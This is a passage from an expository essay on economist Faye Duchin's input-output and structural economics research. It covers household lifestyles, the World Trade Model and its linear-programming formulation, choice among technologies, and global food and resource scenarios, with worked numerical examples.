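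In 1992 Duchin brought the method to industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy flow through industry and affect the environment. *Industrial Input-Output Analysis*, her paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, described two challenges for the new field. It had to find practical ways to reduce and recycle waste, and it needed a framework for judging the long-term advantages of different industrial changes and the bottlenecks they might cause at first. Firms voluntarily adopt some changes because those changes are profitable, but they may not be the most important ones for the whole system.

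An engineer who studies one factory can measure the waste a new process would save there. An input-output model adds the pollution from making the new equipment and subtracts the pollution from making the materials the factory no longer buys. Duchin illustrated this with a numerical example in which different technical and organisational choices changed both costs and pollution. She hoped industrial ecologists would share their first-hand experience in return, because the case studies for the UN had been uneven and had depended more on technical literature.

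Leontief had already added pollution to his model in 1970, and industrial ecologists took up the technique. According to *Supply versus use designs of environmental extensions in input–output analysis*, such models are now a common way to calculate footprints, such as the emissions that a country's consumption causes at home and abroad.

Duchin called her broader approach structural economics and contrasted it with neoclassical economics, the mainstream school. In a typical neoclassical model, every variable has a price, fixed numbers called elasticities determine how far buyers switch between products when prices change, and the solution requires all markets to balance at once. Duchin preferred to measure steel or carbon directly in tons and to let technical experts decide which substitutions were plausible. She was willing to let a model choose the cheapest of several technologies, but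 thought no one could calculate how to maximise the welfare of a whole society.

She conceded that this left the theory incomplete. In *Tracking the Flows of Energy and Materials*, a paper for the National Research Council's chapter on consumption, Duchin (1997) acknowledged that building fewer assumptions into the equations leaves more to be specified in the scenarios. This is a drawback for environmental policy in particular. A carbon tax works by making people buy less of what has become expensive, and a structural model includes that response only if the analyst supplies it.

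### Why households

In her 2003 workshop paper *Household Lifestyles*, Duchin recalled that the Brundtland study had convinced her that technological change in production would not be enough to reverse the major environmental problems. This conclusion goes further than the study's results, which covered only technologies already on the market. But her new study of households did not depend on such a strong claim. If demand can outgrow savings in energy and materials, the analyst needs to know who is buying what, and final demand in the basic model does not include this information.

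Duchin defined a household's lifestyle as the combination of work and consumption that its members arrive at together. Work belongs in the definition because earnings pay for purchases, and one household's purchases provide another's earnings. If everyone stopped buying cars, car workers would lose their incomes, and then many other workers would too.

Economists usually grouped households by income, but Duchin found a more promising scheme in market research. Jonathan Robbin had sorted American postal districts into 40 clusters using census data, car purchases, credit card information and voting records. He found that 34 variables accounted for almost 90 percent of the differences between neighbourhoods. In the mid-1980s, the median household income was $21,916 in "Bohemian Mix", a cluster of inner-city enclaves, and $21,537 in "Mines & Mills", a cluster of struggling steel and mining towns.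 An income classification would put the two together, even though 39 percent of people in the first had a college degree and the median home was worth about $111,000, compared with 9 percent and $46,000 in the second.

Marketing clusters treat everyone in a neighbourhood as living the same way, which was a drawback for her purpose. In the 2003 paper she proposed a few dozen categories that would combine employment and income with the presence of children, type of housing, density of the neighbourhood, ethnicity and stage of life. She also wanted to classify household activities, and her list in *Structural Economics* (1998) included food, clothing, education, health care, recreation and vacations. A family can eat a diet rich in meat or one of rice and vegetables, and each requires different purchases. The list had no separate entry for everyday transport, although Duchin later named transport,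 food and housing as the areas that research had found most important.

As an AT&T fellow in industrial ecology from 1993 to 1995, Duchin tried out the idea on plastics in New York City. She found that households' use and disposal of plastics differed systematically with their affluence and how densely they lived.

### From household types to emissions

The two-industry economy from the start of Duchin's story can show how a change in lifestyles works its way through to emissions. Suppose that all its final demand comes from 90 households, each of which earns and spends 1 unit. Sixty suburban households spend 0.8 on manufactures, including cars and fuel, and 0.2 on services. Thirty town households spend 0.4 on manufactures and 0.6 on services. Manufacturing emits 2 tonnes of carbon per unit of output and services emit 0.5. Now 15 suburban households move into town and adopt the habits of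 their new neighbours:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban households | 60 | 45 |
| Town households | 30 | 45 |
| Final demand for manufactures | 60 | 54 |
| Final demand for services | 30 | 36 |
| Manufacturing output | 105 | 99 |
| Service output | 80 | 84 |
| Carbon emissions (tonnes) | 250 | 240 |
| Income earned in manufacturing | 42 | 39.6 |
| Income earned in services | 48 | 50.4 |

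Households buy 10 percent fewer manufactures, but emissions fall by only 4 percent. Service firms also use manufactures, so a unit of services causes 1.67 tonnes of emissions across the whole supply chain, over three times what the service firm itself emits. A suburban household is responsible for 3 tonnes and a town household for 2.33.

The last two rows raise a further question. Manufacturing now pays out 2.4 units less in income, and if most of that income went to one type of household, that type would have to spend less. Following this loop requires a social accounting matrix, an input-output table that also shows how income reaches different kinds of households and how they spend it. Let h be the list of incomes by household type. A table V gives the income each type earns per unit of each industry's output, a table C gives what each type buys per unit of income, and f is the final demand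 that does not come from households. In the simplest version,

x = Ax + Ch + f, where h = Vx

and therefore

x = (I − A − CV)⁻¹ f

A scenario in which people eat less meat changes C, and one in which farm workers find factory jobs changes V. Duchin's own model in the 1998 book likewise calculates households' incomes and spending along with industrial output, but she still chose the changes in lifestyle herself.

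### Indonesia

Duchin worked out the approach in detail for Indonesia, which had an unusually thorough social accounting matrix for 1985. The matrix divided households into ten types by economic status, whether they were urban or rural, and whether the head worked in agriculture. It also distinguished four occupations and separated paid from unpaid workers.

Duchin already knew Indonesia's economy from a 1993 study she did with Lange and C. Hamilton for the country's planning ministry. The ministry wanted to know what farming technology Indonesia would need to stay self-sufficient in food over the next several decades. The population was growing, its diet was supposed to improve, and some of the most fertile land would go to other uses. Duchin's team adjusted the consumption coefficients for the better diet and the agricultural coefficients for higher yields, then calculated the land required.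 Even under the most optimistic assumptions about yields, Indonesia did not have enough land and would have to import food.

*Structural Economics* uses the same data to study households. After describing the ten household types at length, Duchin runs a scenario of how their lives and the economy might change between 1985 and 2000. The United Nations University in Tokyo, where she was a fellow from 1994 to 1996, paid for part of the work on the book.

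By then she was also asking how much lifestyles mattered compared with other causes, as in her 1996 article "Population Change, Lifestyle and Technology: How Much Difference Can They Make?" in *Population and Development Review*. The effects of population, lifestyle and technology are hard to separate because they multiply one another. World population grew by about 47 percent between 1990 and 2020, and carbon emissions rise by 73 percent in the Brundtland scenario. These figures alone do not show that population growth accounts for most of the rise, because nearly all the additional people live in countries where emissions per head were low. Their effect depends largely on whether they come to eat, travel and build as people do in rich countries.

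In *Global eco-restructuring and technological change in the twenty-first century*, a chapter for the United Nations University, Duchin added that new technologies are easier to introduce in developing countries, which are building new factories, than in rich countries, which are mostly upgrading old ones. She also thought that once populations stopped growing, governments would feel less pressure to create jobs and might turn from growth to the quality of life.

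### Reception and the shortage of household data

In *Structural Economics*, a review for the International Journal of Social Economics, Engelbrecht (2000) considered the inclusion of lifestyles in social accounting a major contribution and the Indonesian scenario a good example of what the method could do. Engelbrecht was less persuaded by Duchin's view that scenarios of sustainable development should allow for stagnant or shrinking output in rich countries, arguing that output can grow without using more materials if knowledge makes up a growing share of production. The objection has some merit, although the two-industry example shows why services are less clean than they look. Engelbrecht also wanted to know who would lose income if growth stopped, and whether new lifestyles change production or changes in production lead to new lifestyles. Duchin's model can trace the consequences of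 either change but cannot determine which comes first.

Engelbrecht also criticized the book for hardly mentioning research on how knowledge spreads between industries and countries, and for giving little space to unpaid work at home, which the reviewer wanted to see valued and broken down by gender. Engelbrecht described the book as largely a compilation of Duchin's earlier work and doubted that her approach amounted to a new paradigm.

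Unpaid work, like much else about households, was hard to describe partly because of problems with the data. Households had no equivalent of the standard industry classification that had for decades let researchers share figures and compare countries. Governments compiled social accounting matrices mainly to find taxable income and plan social services, and most divided households into a handful of income groups. Statistical offices' household surveys were far more detailed, but little of that detail reached the matrices. In poor countries, the households whose lives were changing fastest often did unregistered, untaxed work and had little contact with social services.

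In the 1990s Duchin and her colleagues worked with researchers and statistical offices in Indonesia, the Dominican Republic and Namibia to design household classifications. In 2003 she was still arguing for a common system. She wrote that the only way to test the categories was to select samples of households and find out how they carried out each activity.

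## Rensselaer and the models of world trade and resources

In 1996 Duchin moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, as professor of economics and dean of the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. She stepped down as dean in 2002 and soon afterwards completed the World Trade Model, on which she and her students based most of their later work. According to her curriculum vitae, she took a second appointment, in science and technology studies, in 2012. She is now professor emeritus.

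Duchin was president of the International Input-Output Association from 2004 to 2006 and has been vice president of the International Society for Ecological Economics. She co-founded the journal *Structural Change and Economic Dynamics* and was a managing editor from 1990 to 2009. In 1997 she became a founding member of the editorial board of the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*, which awarded her its Graedel Prize in 2016.

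### The World Trade Model

The World Model used fixed export shares, so it could not shift production to a region that had become cheaper. In *A World Trade Model Based on Comparative Advantage*, Duchin (2003) replaced the shares with a direct comparison of costs. She published the final version in 2005.

Comparative advantage is the principle that a region gains by concentrating on what it makes relatively cheaply, even if another region could make everything for less. Textbooks usually demonstrate it with two countries, two goods, and one or two factors of production, such as labour and land. Duchin extended it to any number of each with linear programming, a method for finding the lowest total cost under a set of linear conditions.

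For each region i, the analyst supplies a table of technical coefficients Aᵢ, a table Fᵢ of the factors each industry needs per unit of output, the prices πᵢ of those factors, the available amounts fᵢ, and final demand yᵢ. The program then chooses the outputs xᵢ:

minimise the sum over all regions of πᵢFᵢxᵢ, subject to

1. Σ(I − Aᵢ)xᵢ ≥ Σyᵢ
2. Fᵢxᵢ ≤ fᵢ in every region
3. pᵢ(I − Aᵢ)xᵢ ≤ pᵢyᵢ in every region

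The first condition requires the world to produce what final users want, and the second limits each region to its own resources. In the third, pᵢ is the set of prices a region would have without trade, which the analyst calculates beforehand. At those prices, a region's imports must be worth at least as much as its exports. Duchin proved that a region then spends no more on factors, at their ordinary prices, than it would without trade.

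Most economic models of this type maximise consumption, but Duchin minimised resource use for a given level of consumption. She wanted to test scenarios in which people deliberately change what they eat or which fuels they burn.

Every linear program has a dual, which attaches a price to each condition. Here the dual gives world prices and scarcity rents. If one region can supply the whole world with a good, the price is that region's cost. If that region runs out of land first, a more expensive region produces the rest, and the price rises to the higher cost. The cheaper region's land then earns the difference as a scarcity rent. A resource earns rent only if a region uses all of it, but the rent can be large even for a resource that nobody pays for, such as river water. When the third condition limits a region's exports, the dual may add a payment that makes the trade worthwhile for that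 region.

### An example with two regions

Suppose that North and South both want food and manufactures. For simplicity, assume that industries buy nothing from each other, every worker earns 1 unit, and land is free. Each unit of food takes one hectare. South has only 80 hectares, while North has more land than it needs.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per unit of food | 4 | 2 |
| Workers per unit of manufactures | 2 | 3 |
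| Food wanted | 50 | 50 |
| Manufactures wanted | 100 | 50 |
| Workers employed without trade | 400 | 250 |
| Food produced with trade | 20 | 80 |
| Manufactures produced with trade | 150 | 0 |
| Workers employed with trade | 380 | 160 |

In the cheapest arrangement, North makes all the manufactures and South grows food until its land runs out, so North grows the last 20 units. Together the two regions need 540 workers instead of 650. Both regions meet the third condition, because each one's imports are worth more than its exports at its own no-trade prices. South exports food worth 60 and imports manufactures worth 150, while North exports manufactures worth 100 and imports food worth 120.

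Food costs 4 on the world market because that is what it costs to grow in North. South grows it for 2, so its land earns a rent of 2 per hectare, or 160 in total. The rent also measures what another hectare in South would be worth to the world, since two workers there could then replace four in North.

North gains nothing from this trade. World prices are the same as its own no-trade prices, and the 20 units it saves in wages equal its trade deficit. In South, wages fall from 250 to 160 and the cost of consumption rises from 250 to 300. Rent brings South's total income to 320, so the region as a whole can pay the higher prices, but residents who own no land are worse off. The third condition does not prevent this because it protects only each region as a whole. If South had 120 hectares, it would grow all the food, the price would fall to 2, and both regions would gain.

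In the example, the model counts the 110 workers whom the regions no longer need as a saving, but whether those workers are better off depends on whether they find other work.

### Results for 1990

Duchin applied the model to 1990 with ten regions, eight goods and three factors, using input-output tables from her study of the Brundtland report. Compared with a world in which every region supplied itself, trade reduced the cost of factors by 16 percent, from $17.9 trillion to $15.0 trillion. Production used 19 percent more land but 14 percent less capital and 8 percent (135 million) fewer workers. Carbon emissions hardly changed, because the world used less energy but burned more coal.

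Landowners gained most. Land's share of income rose from a fraction of a percent to more than 4 percent worldwide, and to nearly a third in middle-income Latin America. China's food became more expensive, but its income from factors of production rose by almost 75 percent, which more than covered the extra cost.

One region, made up of Africa and the poorer Latin American countries, produced nothing, had no income, and imported $1.6 trillion of goods. The third condition does not rule this out, because a region that exports nothing satisfies it automatically. Duchin noted that such a deficit could not continue in a model that covered several periods, and that people might leave the region.

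She also modelled the world as a single region whose industries could draw on land, labour and capital from anywhere. Costs fell to $10.5 trillion, but mainly because low-wage, labour-intensive production took over and used up all the world's available workers and farmland. Duchin linked this result to the economist Ester Boserup's theory that societies adopt new techniques when growing demand exhausts their resources, not simply because the techniques are more productive.

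The first version of the model left out shipping costs. Strømman and Duchin (2005), in *A World Trade Model with Bilateral Trade Based on Comparative Advantage*, added four kinds of ship, the weight of each good and the distances between 11 ports, one for each region. Buyers now compare the delivered cost of a product, so the model can also calculate which regions trade with each other. Including transport raised world factor costs by less than 1 percent. Distance mattered more for natural gas, where freight made up 1.4 percent of what Japan paid for Chinese gas and 11.5 percent of what it paid for gas from the former Soviet Union. Scarcity rent accounted for about two-thirds of the former Soviet Union's export price for gas, since it was the cheapest producer and had reached the limit of its supply.

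### Choosing among technologies

An ordinary input-output table has one column for each industry, representing its average technology. Real industries often use several technologies at once. Mining companies work rich and poor ores at the same time, and some farmers irrigate a crop that others grow with rain. In *Sectors May Use Multiple Technologies Simultaneously* (2011), Duchin and Stephen Levine, an engineer at Tufts University, gave each industry a column for each of its technologies, which makes the table rectangular. The economist Anne Carter, who had worked on the World Model, had already built a model for choosing among technologies. Duchin and Levine added limits on resources, which make it worthwhile to run a second technology alongside the cheapest.

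Suppose farmers in South can irrigate. A unit of irrigated food takes 2.5 workers instead of 2, but only half a hectare. The cheapest plan now uses 60 hectares for 60 units of rain-fed food and the other 20 for 40 units of irrigated food, so North no longer has to farm. The price of food falls from 4 to 3 and the rent from 2 to 1 per hectare. At those prices both methods just cover their costs, since 2 + 1 and 2.5 + 0.5 both equal 3. The two regions need 520 workers in all. North now gains from trade, but South's landowners lose half their rent and would have good reason to oppose irrigation.

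In *The rectangular sector-by-technology model* (2012), Duchin and Levine added this choice to the World Trade Model. They also dealt with a problem in large databases, which used a column of zeros for any industry a country lacked. As a result, a country without oil appeared in the model to produce it at no cost. The rectangular table omits the column but keeps the row, so the country can still import oil. In their three-region example, the industrial region ran short of capital and had to use its labour-intensive factories as well, while the farming region ran out of land. Another unit of land would have reduced world costs by 1.05, and another unit of capital by 0.38.

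David Ricardo explained rent in a similar way two centuries ago, arguing that good land earns a rent when growing demand forces farmers onto worse land. Steenge, Bouwmeester and Carrascal Incera (2018), in *Rents, resources, and multiple technologies; Ricardian mechanisms in input-output modelling*, examined the choice-of-technology model in these terms. Albert Steenge was a long-term collaborator of Duchin's.

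With so many options and limits, an analyst can easily write a scenario that no economy could carry out. In *Choosing among alternative technologies* (2017), Duchin and Levine gave two tests for detecting such scenarios. One checks whether the chosen technologies can produce more than they use up, and the other whether the economy has enough resources to meet demand.

### Tons and dollars

These models measure land in hectares and fuel in tons, while most national tables record only money. In the early 2000s, researchers calculated how much land a country's exports required and got different answers from tables in tons and tables in money. Some attributed the difference to how the physical table treated waste. Weisz and Duchin (2006), in *Physical and Monetary Input-Output Analysis*, showed that the two kinds of table are equivalent if each industry charges all its customers the same price,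 and that prices in the disputed data differed between customers even after the treatment of waste was corrected.

For example, a steel industry might sell 100 tons to carmakers at $2,000 a ton and 100 tons to builders at $1,000 a ton. Carmakers receive half the steel but pay two-thirds of the money, so an analyst who uses the money table will attribute two-thirds of the pollution from steelmaking to cars. This paper is her most cited journal article by the counts in EconPapers' *Details about Faye Duchin*, with 60 citations, compared with 31 for the World Trade Model.

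### Food, water and materials

Duchin's doctoral students carried out many of the applications. In the first empirical study to use the World Trade Model (2007), Roxana Juliá examined how far trade could help agriculture adjust to climate change. She and Duchin later added population growth to the analysis. Lining He studied what the west and centre of China could produce competitively with better transport links. Carlos López-Morales examined fees and limits on the water that Mexican farmers withdraw, and whether food production would move to the country's wetter regions. Duchin's summaries in *Empirical articles since 2005* also include a study of the aluminium industry that she did with Anders Strømman and Edgar Hertwich, which compared the cheapest pattern of world production with the one that emits the least carbon.

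Nathaniel Springer wrote his 2011 dissertation on the future food supply. In *Feeding Nine Billion People Sustainably* (2014), Springer and Duchin ran scenarios for the middle of the century, when a larger population would also be eating better. If farmers met the demand only by using more land and water, they would clear forests and worsen regional water shortages. Less resource-intensive diets combined with higher yields, especially in Africa, could avoid both and limit the rise in food prices. Farming and food exports would move decisively from rich countries to Africa and Latin America.

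This is a sharp change from the 1990 results, in which Africa produced nothing. Springer and Duchin attributed the advantage to unused land and water and to the potential for higher yields. That potential is plausible, but the scenario assumes the higher yields. They acknowledged that the new diets and technologies might not come about without incentives.

Duchin later worked with López-Morales and Ignacio Cazcarro, her former postdoctoral researcher, to estimate what it would cost to replace the protein that people get from fish. In *The global economic costs of substituting dietary protein from fish with meat* (Cazcarro, López-Morales and Duchin 2019), they ran separate scenarios for meat, for dairy products, and for grains and legumes. Meat or dairy would cost several trillion dollars more each year, because animals need pasture, feed crops and water. Meat and dairy prices would also rise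 steeply as higher-cost producers entered the market, and owners of scarce land and water would collect the rents. Grains and legumes would cost far less, although farmers would have to change what they grow and where.

The cost is large for a food that supplies only about a sixth of the world's animal protein. It is best read as an estimate of what fisheries are worth, since nobody proposes to give up fish altogether. A grant for research on the world's rivers paid for the work. Cazcarro and colleagues suggested using the method to study fish farming and the effects of large new dams on fish habitats.

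In 2019 Duchin and Levine treated recycling as another technology that competes with mining. Summarizing the work in *Selected conceptual articles since 2005*, Duchin explains that extensive recycling would affect regions very differently. Countries that depend on resource exports would lose income, while those with few minerals but many old buildings and machines could recover materials from them.

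Duchin's latest article on EconPapers is a 2022 water study with Maria Amaya, Erich Hester and John Little. It links a hydrological model to an economic one to compare ways of protecting downstream areas from the effects of upstream development.

### Least cost and actual trade

The World Trade Model assigns the world's production to the cheapest regions. Unless the analyst adds them, it leaves out tariffs, farm subsidies, government protection of industries considered vital, and firms' tendency to stay where they already have factories. Duchin calls efficiency a default assumption that government policies can override. An analyst can, for instance, require a region to grow half its own food and see how much that adds to world costs.

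Historical evidence supports the idea that comparative advantage influences trade. Japan traded very little until the 1850s, so economists can compare its prices before and after it opened its ports. Bernhofen (2005), in *The Empirics of Comparative Advantage*, considers this episode a strong case for the theory. The theory's prediction is essentially Duchin's third condition, that imports are worth at least as much as exports at the prices a country had before trade. But many patterns of trade meet that condition, and the evidence from Japan does not show that actual world trade follows the cheapest of them.

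A more serious difficulty, evident in Duchin's own results, is that a world could come very close to minimising its costs and still look nothing like the model's solution. When she sampled the possible solutions for 1990, she found thousands that cost within 1 percent of the best one, some with a very different division of labour. In the version with shipping, world costs barely changed, but Latin America went from producing no oil to producing a tenth of the world's supply. In the same results, Australia and New Zealand mine all the world's minerals other than fuels, because the data put no limit on their ores.

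The totals for world cost and resource use therefore deserve more confidence than the results for particular regions. This supports the main finding on fish protein, which concerns cost, but weakens the prediction that farming will move to Africa and Latin America. Duchin had proposed testing the model by comparing its results with past trade. Her published figures for 1990 instead compare the model's results with a world without trade, which shows what trade could save but not how well the model describes actual trade.

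### The proposal for a dynamic model

The World Trade Model also describes only one moment. It can show that Africa should export more food, but not how long it would take to build the irrigation works and ports, or what the builders would need in the meantime. In 2017 Duchin proposed a dynamic model of the world economy, starting from the dynamic model she and Szyld had published in 1985. It would list the buildings and equipment each technology requires, and prices would have to cover the cost of new capital as well as consumption. The equations would also have to be compatible with the linear programs for trade and choice of technology.

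Her paper presented the first step, a dynamic model of a single region with a choice among technologies. She wrote that existing databases lacked the information about capital needed for the world model, and that researchers would have to compile or estimate it.
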